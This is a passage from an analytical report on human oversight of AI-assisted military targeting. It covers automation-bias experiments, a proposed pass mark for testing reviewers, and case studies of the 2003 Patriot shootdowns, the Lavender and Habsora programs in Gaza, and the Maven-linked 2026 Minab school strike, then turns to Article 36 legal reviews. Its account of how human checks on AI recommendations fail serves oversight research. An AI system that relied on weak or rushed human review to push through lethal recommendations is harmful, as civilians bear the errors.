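A much larger study of Israeli military personnel found the opposite tendency. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting program and tested 2,015 people in two experiments. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the program, especially if the strike would cause much collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. The study's abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military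 Support* (Schneier, 2026), describes "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

Shereshevsky writes that the experiments found no automation bias and that lawyers have too readily assumed it. His criticism of the lawyers is fair, but a person can trust a program less than a human officer and still trust it too much. To test for that, researchers would have to include strikes that participants could recognize as wrong and count how many they refuse. Neither Shereshevsky's account nor the abstract gives such a count. The effect of the extra detail is also hard to judge, because more approvals are an improvement only if the recommendations are right. Shereshevsky himself urges caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

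In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months in a simulated command post with an adviser, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. They then faced a written dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answer (49 per cent of those with the robot and 48 per cent of those with the human). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again.

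The dilemma has no agreed answer, so the study measures how advice influenced the cadets' answers, not whether it led them into error. All the cadets received advice, so some may have changed their minds only because the researchers asked the question again. The result still matters for proportionality judgements, which also require a commander to weigh civilian deaths. It suggests that about half of the officers making such judgements might answer differently depending on the last advice they receive.

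Studies of more senior officers have mostly measured attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges on what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions. Such answers help designers, but officers who sincerely promise to check every recommendation may not do so when they are tired.

### Why the results differ

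Expertise matters, but knowing about AI is different from knowing the task. The West Point cadets knew more about AI than the public and were also better at recognising the aircraft. Someone who can see that the tail doesn't match the AI's identification has a reason to reject it, whereas someone who only knows that AI makes mistakes can't tell whether this is one of them. Even so, domain knowledge may not prevent automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 experiments and found that studies disagreed on whether even experts show this bias. It attributes the disagreement to poorly described tasks and a lack of tests on the systems' intended users.

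In the nine-country study, people switched to the adviser's answer more often in the hard rounds, when a distinguishing feature was completely hidden. Switching can be sensible if the adviser has information they lack, but not if whatever hides the feature, such as a tarpaulin, confuses the adviser too.

People decide more slowly when the stakes are higher, but not necessarily better. The Israeli participants became more reluctant to rely on the program when more civilians were at risk. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a civilian experiment, people took longer when more depended on the decision, yet they tended to defer to wrong AI advice more often. The difference in deference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence, but a tester should still not treat a long pause as proof of careful review.

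Explanations can increase trust without improving decisions. Ziadeh and Knoche describe how explanations from one system made people more confident, while those from another made them more doubtful. Too much information can overload users, who then either accept whatever the AI recommends or stop using it. One test in *From Text to Trust* added analysis written by a language model to AI predictions about people's income and risk of reoffending, but this did not significantly change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. An explanation helps a reviewer only if it looks different when the recommendation is wrong. For example, a system could give the same fluent explanation about wheel spacing and engine heat for the dairy lorry as for an army lorry.

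### Which remedies work

Governments mention training more often than any other remedy, but the evidence that it works is thin. The West Point result is encouraging, but the study did not assign some cadets to training and others to none. If Horowitz and Kahn are right about the curve, a half-day introduction to AI could make things worse by moving people from suspicion to overconfidence. An academy could find out whether training helps, at little expense, by teaching half of a class how the software fails and the other half how to recognise vehicles in poor light, then testing both halves on the same wrong recommendations.

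The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence, but the researchers varied the description independently of whether the advice was right, so the cadets could not use it to judge the advice. In service, such a label is useful only under the operating conditions covered by the tests.

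Showing reviewers the software's uncertainty has better support, though the evidence comes from civilian tasks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists it as one of two main approaches to reducing overreliance, alongside making users consider the evidence for themselves. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that people answering medical questions agreed with a language model less often, and were right more often, when it began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". However, the displayed confidence has to be accurate, because if the software is overconfident, as the US Air Force's experimental program was, showing its confidence will make reviewers' decisions worse. Testers should check that about 90 per cent of the recommendations marked "90 per cent" are correct in every set of conditions where the army will use the software.

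Another proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that steps like this reduced overreliance in a meal-planning task, although participants liked the most effective designs least. But Holbrook's participants also committed to an answer first, and most still gave it up when the robot disagreed. Holbrook's experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it cannot show whether answering first helped.

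A first judgement would probably protect more people if a disagreement led to a new check. If the reviewer judges someone to be a civilian and the program classifies them as military, the rules could require the reviewer to consult another sensor or a colleague before anyone attacks. The first judgement may not stay independent of the program for long. In the experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and the errors did not fade over later trials. An army should therefore occasionally test its experienced reviewers without the program.

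Limits on pace are necessary, but extra time with the same unclear picture may help little. The aircraft experiments cannot isolate the effect of time, because the hard rounds were both shorter and more obscured. A better design would vary time independently of difficulty and of when the advice appears. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) does part of this by varying how much time people have and when they can consult a language model.

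A faster pace also increases the number of decisions, and with it the number of errors that reviewers miss. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with software that could generate 50 a day. If one in ten targets is wrong and reviewers catch 40 per cent of the errors, the human process leads to six wrong attacks a year and the software to about 1,095. Reviewers catch the same share of errors in both cases, so a rule that sets only a catch rate would not distinguish between them.

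### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of these participants were rested, safe and alone with a screen. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and participants earned 0.1 per cent of the course's marks for completing it. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task was not especially stressful. A reviewer in the tenth hour of a shift, whose friends died in yesterday's attack, may be more careless or more eager to approve. Ethical rules prevent researchers from frightening people that much, so experiments can't measure how large the effect would be.

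Rank is easier to study, but the experiments above did not test its effect. In the aircraft task, participants could reject advice without explaining the decision to a senior officer. Kahn and colleagues warn that military procedures might instruct staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, and suggest laboratory experiments with teams. In one version, a senior officer would ask every few minutes why a target was still awaiting a decision, and researchers would compare how many errors the team caught with and without these interruptions.

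The frequency of errors in the experiments may distort the results more than the absence of fear. The advice in the aircraft rounds was wrong about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to buy a program that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves, because they stop expecting any.

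Small design choices can also change an experiment's result. Raji (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, warns that the design can bias participants. For example, people who are asked for a first answer may then defend it, and soldiers who know that researchers are studying their judgement may exercise more judgement than usual. The aircraft experiments measured only one kind of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. They could not measure how often people fail to notice a danger because the software gave no warning.

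More realistic exercises are useful but harder to interpret. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a pilot study of AI advice on the battlefield, after which the researchers recommended more controlled experiments because other differences could have influenced the result. They then used a more abstract choice experiment. An army needs both kinds of study. A controlled experiment can compare two screen designs, and an overnight exercise with the unit's own officers gives a more realistic figure for how many errors they catch.

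### What a pass mark would have to specify

A pass mark for oversight should start from the share of wrong attacks a government is prepared to tolerate. Let *e* be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *u* the share of correct recommendations they overrule. The share of approved targets that are wrong is then

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *u*)].

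In the earlier example, *e* is 10 per cent, *c* is 40 per cent and *u* is 5 per cent, which gives 6.6 per cent. To bring this down to 1 per cent with the same software, reviewers would have to catch 92 of the 100 errors. If they could not, the army would need better software or a second source of information.

Catching 92 of 100 errors in a test would not show that the reviewers' true rate is at least 92 per cent, because luck might account for some of the catches. To show that with 95 per cent confidence, they would have to catch at least 97. If each of the 1,000 recommendations took five minutes to review, twelve reviewers dividing them up would need about seven hours each. Each reviewer would see only about eight errors, so the result would apply to the group, and a pass mark for individuals would require a longer test.

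| What the pass mark must state | An example for the targeting program |
|---|---|
| The people and the system | The unit's own reviewers, late in a normal shift, with the current software version |
| The errors | 100 wrong recommendations, including real mistakes by the software that are hard to see |
| Errors caught | At least 97 of 100 |
| Correct recommendations overruled | No more than 5 per cent |
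| Pace | No faster in service than in the test |
| Understanding | Reviewers can predict which of a set of new pictures the software will misread |
| Stopping | The attack breaks off within a stated time in 59 trials out of 59 |
| Authority | Reviewers can refuse a target while a superior is pressing for approval |
| Retesting | After every significant change to the software, the staff or the type of target |

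The numbers are illustrative, but a government would have to fill in every row. Hard-to-see errors matter most, because obvious ones would inflate the score, as they could in the drone's assurance case. Testers should also run the software without reviewers, and the reviewers without the software, to see whether the two work better together than either does alone.

Planting 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations suits software that is wrong one time in ten. If the software is wrong one time in a thousand, that many errors would make reviewers more alert than they normally are. The unit could instead insert an occasional false target into ordinary work over several months, with a reliable block that prevents anyone from attacking it. This would take longer, and the block would need its own tests, but it would measure how well reviewers catch an error after hundreds of correct recommendations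 have given them little reason to expect one.

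## Evidence from wars and accidents

Experiments leave out much of the pressure of war, so evidence about oversight in real operations comes mainly from attacks that went wrong. Three cases are especially useful: the American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the software Israel has used to recommend targets in Gaza, and the 2026 strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab. For each, one can ask what testing had shown, what people could see and change, what records existed, who investigated and who was held accountable.

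The public record is much fuller for Patriot because British and American inquiries published summaries. For Gaza, the public has the accounts of unnamed officers and the military's denial. Most of what is known about the causes of the Minab strike comes from leaks about an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system of radars, computers and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its software followed programmed rules and did not learn from examples, but its crews, like users of newer AI, had to decide quickly whether to believe a machine's identification.

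The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the first shootdown. Late on 22 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew thought the missile was heading for them. Following their rules of engagement, they sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

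The inquiry found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's reply system had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

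A working reply from the Tornado would have prevented the attack by itself, and a longer wait probably would have too. Many safeguards failed that night, and the failures were connected. The inquiry thought, for example, that the missing communications equipment might have made it harder for the battery to obtain the codes. Anyone who had multiplied the small chances of each failure would therefore have underestimated the danger, as in the invented drone's assurance case.

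Accounts differ on how much time and experience the crew had. The British summary puts the time to decide at about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different starting points, but the difference matters because a minute is enough time to call the neighbouring battery and ten seconds hardly is. The British inquiry considered the crew fully trained, whereas FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, describes the operators as newly trained. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

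After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. John Hawley, a psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, thinks this arrangement contributed to the next shootdown. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that radar interference on 2 April produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

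The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from US Central Command. In this version, operators at two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile, grew more confident as their reports agreed, and the command centre ordered two launches. If Hawley is right, the officer needed to know what mode the batteries were in, whereas if Central Command is right, the operators needed an independent source of information. Similar radars running similar software can repeat the same error.

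### What the Army knew about Patriot beforehand

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements by American units during the invasion, of which two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so the batteries shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 sorties. Only nine real missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending, so even a very low rate of false alarms per flight meant that a large share of the engagements were mistakes.

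By the rule of three, testers would have needed about 61,500 clean trials to show in advance that the rate was below one in 20,500. They needed far fewer to discover the fault. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct this, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's errors but never tested whether they could. Evaluators often dismissed human errors as training problems that could be fixed later, and most were never fixed.

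The identification system had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 about the dangers of relying on Patriot's automatic mode. In 2004 a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

Patriot operated under an official requirement for "positive human control". According to Hawley, nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and officials considered it met with little more than "a warm body" at the console. This is a warning for governments now choosing between "meaningful" and "context-appropriate" control. The Patriot crews were present, had a formal power to refuse and had passed their drills, but they lacked the information and training to use that power well.

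### What changed after the inquiries

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The batteries launched no more missiles in that war. But an attacking ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for approval, so the rule would have been dangerous if Iraq had fired more of them. Hawley supports automatic firing against a large salvo, which could overwhelm human operators. The best level of control depends on the mix of threats and friendly aircraft in the sky, and in 2003 there were many friendly aircraft.

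The Army later improved the software, added more supervision of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. The British inquiry led to recommendations for an identification check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. The American changes did not remove the problem. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft, incidents Hawley calls "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software largely left out these human problems. In 2010 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' capabilities and training. Hawley was still reporting similar errors in 2017, especially when tests departed from the script.

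### Lavender and Habsora in Gaza

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the Israeli military had used a program of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects it might kill. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, based the +972 Magazine article on unnamed intelligence sources. A second program, Habsora ("the Gospel"), suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to examine.

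The best-known figures come from Abraham's sources. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one source described spending about 20 seconds on each target early in the war before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The article also put Lavender's errors at about 10 per cent of cases. The Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

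The error rate reportedly came from an intelligence unit's check of a random sample. According to sources cited by Ynet, the unit concluded that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate, and the military then approved its extensive use. Random sampling is a sound method. If the unit had checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the true error rate would probably lie between about 7 and 14 per cent. It is less clear how the checkers knew who was a militant. If they consulted the same phone records and files as Lavender, they could have repeated its mistakes and counted them as correct. The result also depends on how they classified people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

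According to an analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. If the reported error rate of 10 per cent is right, 3,000 of 30,000 names would be wrong. This estimate counts people wrongly marked, and the military may not have attacked all of them. It leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in attacks on people Lavender had identified correctly.

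An officer who checks only whether a target is male can catch an error only when the target is a woman. The share of wrong targets among the men the officer approves would stay close to 10 per cent.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. Its rules require an analyst to examine each possible target independently and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. After a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm, a commander decides whether to strike. The IDF says the tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors, but it gives no error rate, review times or count of the suggestions analysts have rejected.

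Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the opposing accounts. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan support the military's position, describing the tools as "a very preliminary" part of targeting. The accounts partly cover different things, since the IDF describes its rules and Abraham's sources describe what officers did. An officer in a hurry could spend 20 seconds on an independent examination that the rules require. But the sources also said that the army did not require officers to check the underlying intelligence early in the war, which directly contradicts the IDF's account.

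Both sides accept that the programs exist and that analysts use them to look for targets. The error rate, the review times and the programs' role in any particular death remain unconfirmed. The orders in force in late 2023, and logs of when each officer opened and approved a file, could settle much of the dispute. No outside body appears to have published an examination of the orders or the logs.

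Lavender's accuracy may also have changed over time. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Suspects who learn that their phones are used to identify them may give the phones to relatives, so a sample from the first weeks would be weak evidence of the system's accuracy in later months.

Estimates of civilian harm depended on software too. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes press reports of a map that divided Gaza into 620 sections and used mobile-phone data to show how many residents had left each one. The system reportedly tracked more than a million phones. It could show a commander that a section was still crowded, but a family whose phones had run out of power might seem to have left.

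### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. Fifty teams working in parallel could have spent 72 minutes per target at the same overall pace, and planners may have reviewed many targets long before the war. To find the review time, an investigator would need to know when each reviewer opened a file, what the reviewer consulted and when the approval came.

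The pace still matters, because if one approved target in a hundred were wrong, the forces might carry out ten wrong strikes before they understood the first.

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, though a criminal conviction would require stronger proof. The strike and the heavy loss of life are well established, but the causes of the strike are not.

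Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review gave Bloomberg the fullest account of the causes. According to Torpey's report of that account, people inside the Pentagon realised within hours that an American strike had hit the school. The officials also described several preventable failures, including overreliance on Palantir's technology. Earlier reports had blamed outdated targeting data, and Newsweek adds that staff ignored warnings. EconoTimes, also citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

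If these reports are right, the error was one that an ordinary review could easily miss. A program may recommend a building as a target with high confidence because a database still lists it as military, and a reviewer who checks the same database will find the same entry. Only a source with a different origin, such as a recent photograph or a current map of schools, would reveal the mistake. The outdated entry could also have misled planners who had no AI, so the data may have mattered more than the software.

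Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). This is compatible with part of the officials' account, because people can rely too heavily on software that works as intended. Both sides also have an interest in the answer, since Palantir wants to sell Maven and officials may prefer to blame a supplier's product for what their colleagues failed to check.

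Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, although Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). A developer needs to see how a customer uses its model to vouch for that use or learn from its failures. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call. A human may well have done so, but that would not show what that person knew about the building.

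The Pentagon's inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. On 19 June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the investigation as being in its final stages. Members of Congress demanded the results on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. Nine months is not unusual for such an inquiry, since the British summary on the Tornado took almost 14 months and the American findings on the F/A-18 took 20.

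### How one failure can hide another

| | Patriot | Gaza | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier testing | Tests had shown misclassification | A reported sample found 90 per cent accuracy | No public results |
| What people could see and change | A symbol and an unanswered challenge; they could hold fire | Disputed: full intelligence, or a 20-second check | Unknown |
| Records | Flight recorder, wreckage and testimony | Not public | Interviews, not public |
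| Investigation | British and American inquiries with public summaries | No published inquiry into the software | Unpublished Pentagon inquiry; UN mission |
| Public explanation | Partial | A denial, without figures | Leaks and denials |

In the Patriot case, confidence in human oversight hid a failure of assurance. Developers relied on the crews to catch the computer's mistakes, while the Army trained the crews to trust the computer. Each thought the safeguard it relied on was enough, and nobody had tested the two together. The standby rule then added a human step without ensuring that the person taking it knew what it would do.

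In Gaza, assurance may have been better than oversight. If Abraham's sources are right, the military measured Lavender's error rate before approving wide use. If so, the failure was to accept that rate while giving officers no realistic way to reduce it. This would not be visible in the approval records unless they included review times, because an approval after 20 seconds would otherwise look the same as one after an hour. If the IDF is right, its logs should show long reviews and many rejected suggestions, and publishing the totals would support its case without revealing individual targets.

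The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Minab strike, so the public record does not show whether assurance or oversight failed. Outdated data points to a failure of assurance, because somebody should have checked that the information was current. Ignored warnings would be a failure of oversight. Without the findings, other users of Maven cannot tell from the public record which failure to correct. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the officer who approved the strike had a fair chance to refuse it or would be taking the blame for other people's decisions.

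### Who investigated and who faced consequences

Militaries had to investigate mistaken attacks long before they used AI. Some well-known American cases show what the resulting accountability has looked like.

| Incident | What investigators published | Consequences for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| The cruiser USS Vincennes shoots down an Iranian airliner, 1988; 290 dead | A Navy report with parts withheld | No punishment |
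| Aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999; 3 dead | An official explanation | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six |
| Patriot shoots down a British Tornado, 2003; 2 dead | A British summary | None mentioned in the summary |
| Patriot shoots down a US Navy F/A-18, 2003; 1 dead | An American summary | No discipline, according to Central Command |
| An aircraft attacks a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, 2015; 42 dead | A long report with parts withheld | Administrative discipline for 16 people; no criminal charges |
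| Missiles hit the school in Minab, 2026; more than 150 dead | Nothing by 26 November | Unknown |

None of the completed cases led to a criminal conviction, which is consistent with the legal difficulty of convicting people who did not intend to hit civilians or allies. Accountability came mostly through discipline and public explanation.

The airliner case shows how much that work depends on records. Crew members aboard the Vincennes reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but tapes from the ship's combat system showed that it was climbing. The computer's data was right and the crew had misread it, the reverse of what happened with the Tornado. Without the tapes, investigators might have wrongly blamed the computer. The United States later paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability, so compensation did not depend on finding a guilty officer.

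It is unclear who would have been punished for shooting down the F/A-18. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had directed the battalion, because it thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Central Command told The Washington Post that no discipline was warranted. Both statements could be true if a superior rejected the recommendation. Hawley thought a reprimand was undeserved because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He traced the errors to designers, trainers and commanders whose decisions went back years, and the board's proposal would not have punished any of them.

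The pilot's father, Dennis White, had flown in combat and did not want the operators punished. Relatives may want an explanation more than a penalty, but the government's summary came after 20 months and did not explain why the operators had mistaken a jet for a faster missile. The British government did somewhat better with the Tornado. As the defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament (Caplin (2004)), it placed its summary in the House of Commons library, where legislators could use it to question him.

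### What incident records leave out

Incident records show combinations of failures that no tester thought to try. A tester might have disconnected a Patriot battery's communications or flown an aircraft with a broken reply system, but would have been unlikely to do both while also leaving out a set of codes. Records can also show which earlier warnings deserved attention. But the Defense Science Board found that investigators often had too little data to identify the exact causes of the incidents, even with wreckage, a flight recorder and witnesses from two countries.

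Published cases are a biased sample. Armed forces are more likely to investigate thoroughly when their own people or allies die, because they have the wreckage, the witnesses and bereaved families at home. Besides the Patriot inquiries, there is the US Navy's investigation of the cruiser that shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s in December 2024. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* covers the published findings. When a missile hits a house in enemy territory, investigators may not be able to reach it, and the attacking force may never learn that it made a mistake.

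Changes in terminology can make cases harder to find. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the Pentagon has replaced the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The article covers an American F-16 that another American aircraft brought down in December 2026, and mentions three F-15Es that Kuwaiti air defences shot down in March. It does not describe automation's role in these losses, so they are not yet evidence for or against automation.

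Successes are also missing. When a program correctly warns that a building is a school and an officer cancels the attack, there is usually no damage and no news story. A list of disasters therefore cannot show whether software makes targeting better or worse overall. Nor can it be used to calculate an error rate, because it doesn't include the number of attacks that went as intended. The Patriot case is unusual because a count of friendly flights was published.

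Supporters of military AI face the same difficulty when they claim that it spares civilians. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths does not prove that Maven caused it, since commanders may have ordered more strikes, chosen targets in more crowded places or accepted greater risks to civilians. A fair test would compare civilian deaths per strike with and without the software, for similar targets under similar rules. Armed forces hold much of the data this requires, but often do not know how many civilians a strike killed.

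## Legal reviews, audits and checks between states

Lawyers, auditors and exercise planners can examine an armed force before a mistaken strike kills anyone, looking for untested conditions and unclear lines of authority that investigators would otherwise find too late. Most of their findings stay inside the ministry that asked for them, so a method that satisfies a defence minister may give a parliament or a neighbouring state no evidence.

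### How a legal review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The duty applies in peacetime, starts with early research and covers weapons bought off the shelf.

Article 36 does not specify who should conduct the review. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a state may keep a standing committee, convene one for each weapon or assign the review to a single official. A commander could also conduct it with a legal adviser, though on a battlefield the two would rarely have the technical knowledge needed to review AI. In Britain, serving military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out the reviews, according to the ministry's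 *UK weapon reviews*.

Reviewers generally work through five questions:

1. Is this a new weapon, means or method of warfare, or a change large enough to make an old one new?
2. Does a treaty or customary rule ban this kind of weapon outright, as with chemical weapons?
3. Is the weapon indiscriminate by nature, or does it cause unnecessary suffering or forbidden damage to the environment?
4. In its expected use, could the forces that will have it follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions?
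5. If it would be lawful only in some circumstances, what restrictions must the state impose?

No treaty bans the hypothetical drone, so its reviewers would spend most of their time on the last two questions. They might approve it for open country in summer and forbid its use near roads that refugees are taking. Goussac and Liivoja (2026) argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that a review of AI should set out such conditions, because the lawfulness of many systems depends more on how forces use them than on their design. The army should copy the conditions into its launch orders, because they protect people only if they reach the officer who draws the rectangle.

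Reviewers need not be engineers, but Buchan says they must understand the system's training, test results, computer models and likely effects. For the drone, they should ask how often it attacks civilian vehicles, over what terrain, in how many trials and with which version of the software. A lawyer who has seen only the manufacturer's brochure can identify the terrain but not the software version. The supplier often holds the best data and may withhold it to protect trade secrets or avoid liability.

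If reviewers conclude that the weapon's expected use would be unlawful, their advice should override everyone else's. Even if they find the use lawful, officials can reject the weapon as unreliable, unethical or too expensive.

### Software that changes after approval

Lawyers normally review a weapon at a fixed point and assume that the army will use the version they examined, but suppliers increasingly sell AI as a service and keep retraining it. Suppose a review of the drone takes eight weeks and the supplier releases a new recogniser every four. By the time the lawyers sign, the army will have received two newer versions. The lawyers must then decide whether either version is new enough to need another review, and Article 36 does not define "new".

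They could sort types of change in advance by how much legal review each needs. A new layout for the maintenance screen would need none. If the supplier retrained the recogniser for the same vehicles and terrain, a lawyer might only check that it did at least as well on civilian vehicles as before. A new type of target, a new kind of terrain or the loss of the operator's abort button would require a full review. The contract would have to require the supplier to report every change so that lawyers could sort it.

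In the United States, the January 2026 memorandum pushed for speed. It asked for new models within 30 days of release and created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which Courtney says can waive requirements not set by statute. American legal reviews of weapons rest on department policy, so the board might in principle be able to waive them.

### How many states review, and what they cover

Few states are publicly known to conduct reviews. ICRC (2016) put the number at 15 to 20, when 174 states had ratified the Protocol. Its examples included the United States, which has not ratified it. Buchan (2019) put the number at fewer than 20. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine states: the United States, Britain, New Zealand, Germany, Switzerland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway.

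These figures are old and cover only what states have disclosed. Some governments may review weapons in secret. Others may rely on the seller's review when they buy a finished drone, although the seller may have joined different treaties and tested the drone over different terrain.

The United States and Israel both review weapons though neither is a party to the Protocol, and the US government has said it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Goussac and Liivoja find another legal basis for reviews in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states must "respect and ensure respect" for humanitarian law. They consider Article 1 better suited to AI because it is not confined to new weapons or to the period before use. Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires a review before fielding, but considers it narrower than Article 36 in other respects, because Article 36 reviews start at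 the research stage and cover all of a state's international obligations.

It is unclear whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. A ministry could argue that a program that ranks targets is not a weapon, means or method of warfare because it does not fire anything. *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), an earlier Lieber Institute article by Goussac and Liivoja, favours a "functional approach", in which reviewers ask whether international law regulates what the software does. The law regulates how attackers choose targets, so a target-ranking program would need a review, but a payroll program would not. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, by Vestner and Rossi, adds that reviewers of AI used in targeting must apply the law of targeting as well as the law of weapons. This advice is sensible, but a government that reads Article 36 narrowly is free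 to ignore it.

During the drafting of the Protocol in the 1970s, some states proposed an international body to judge new weapons. Few states supported the idea, so each state was left to review its own weapons. A national reviewer can apply existing law to a drone but cannot decide how much human involvement the law should require of all states.

### What the contract entitles the army to see

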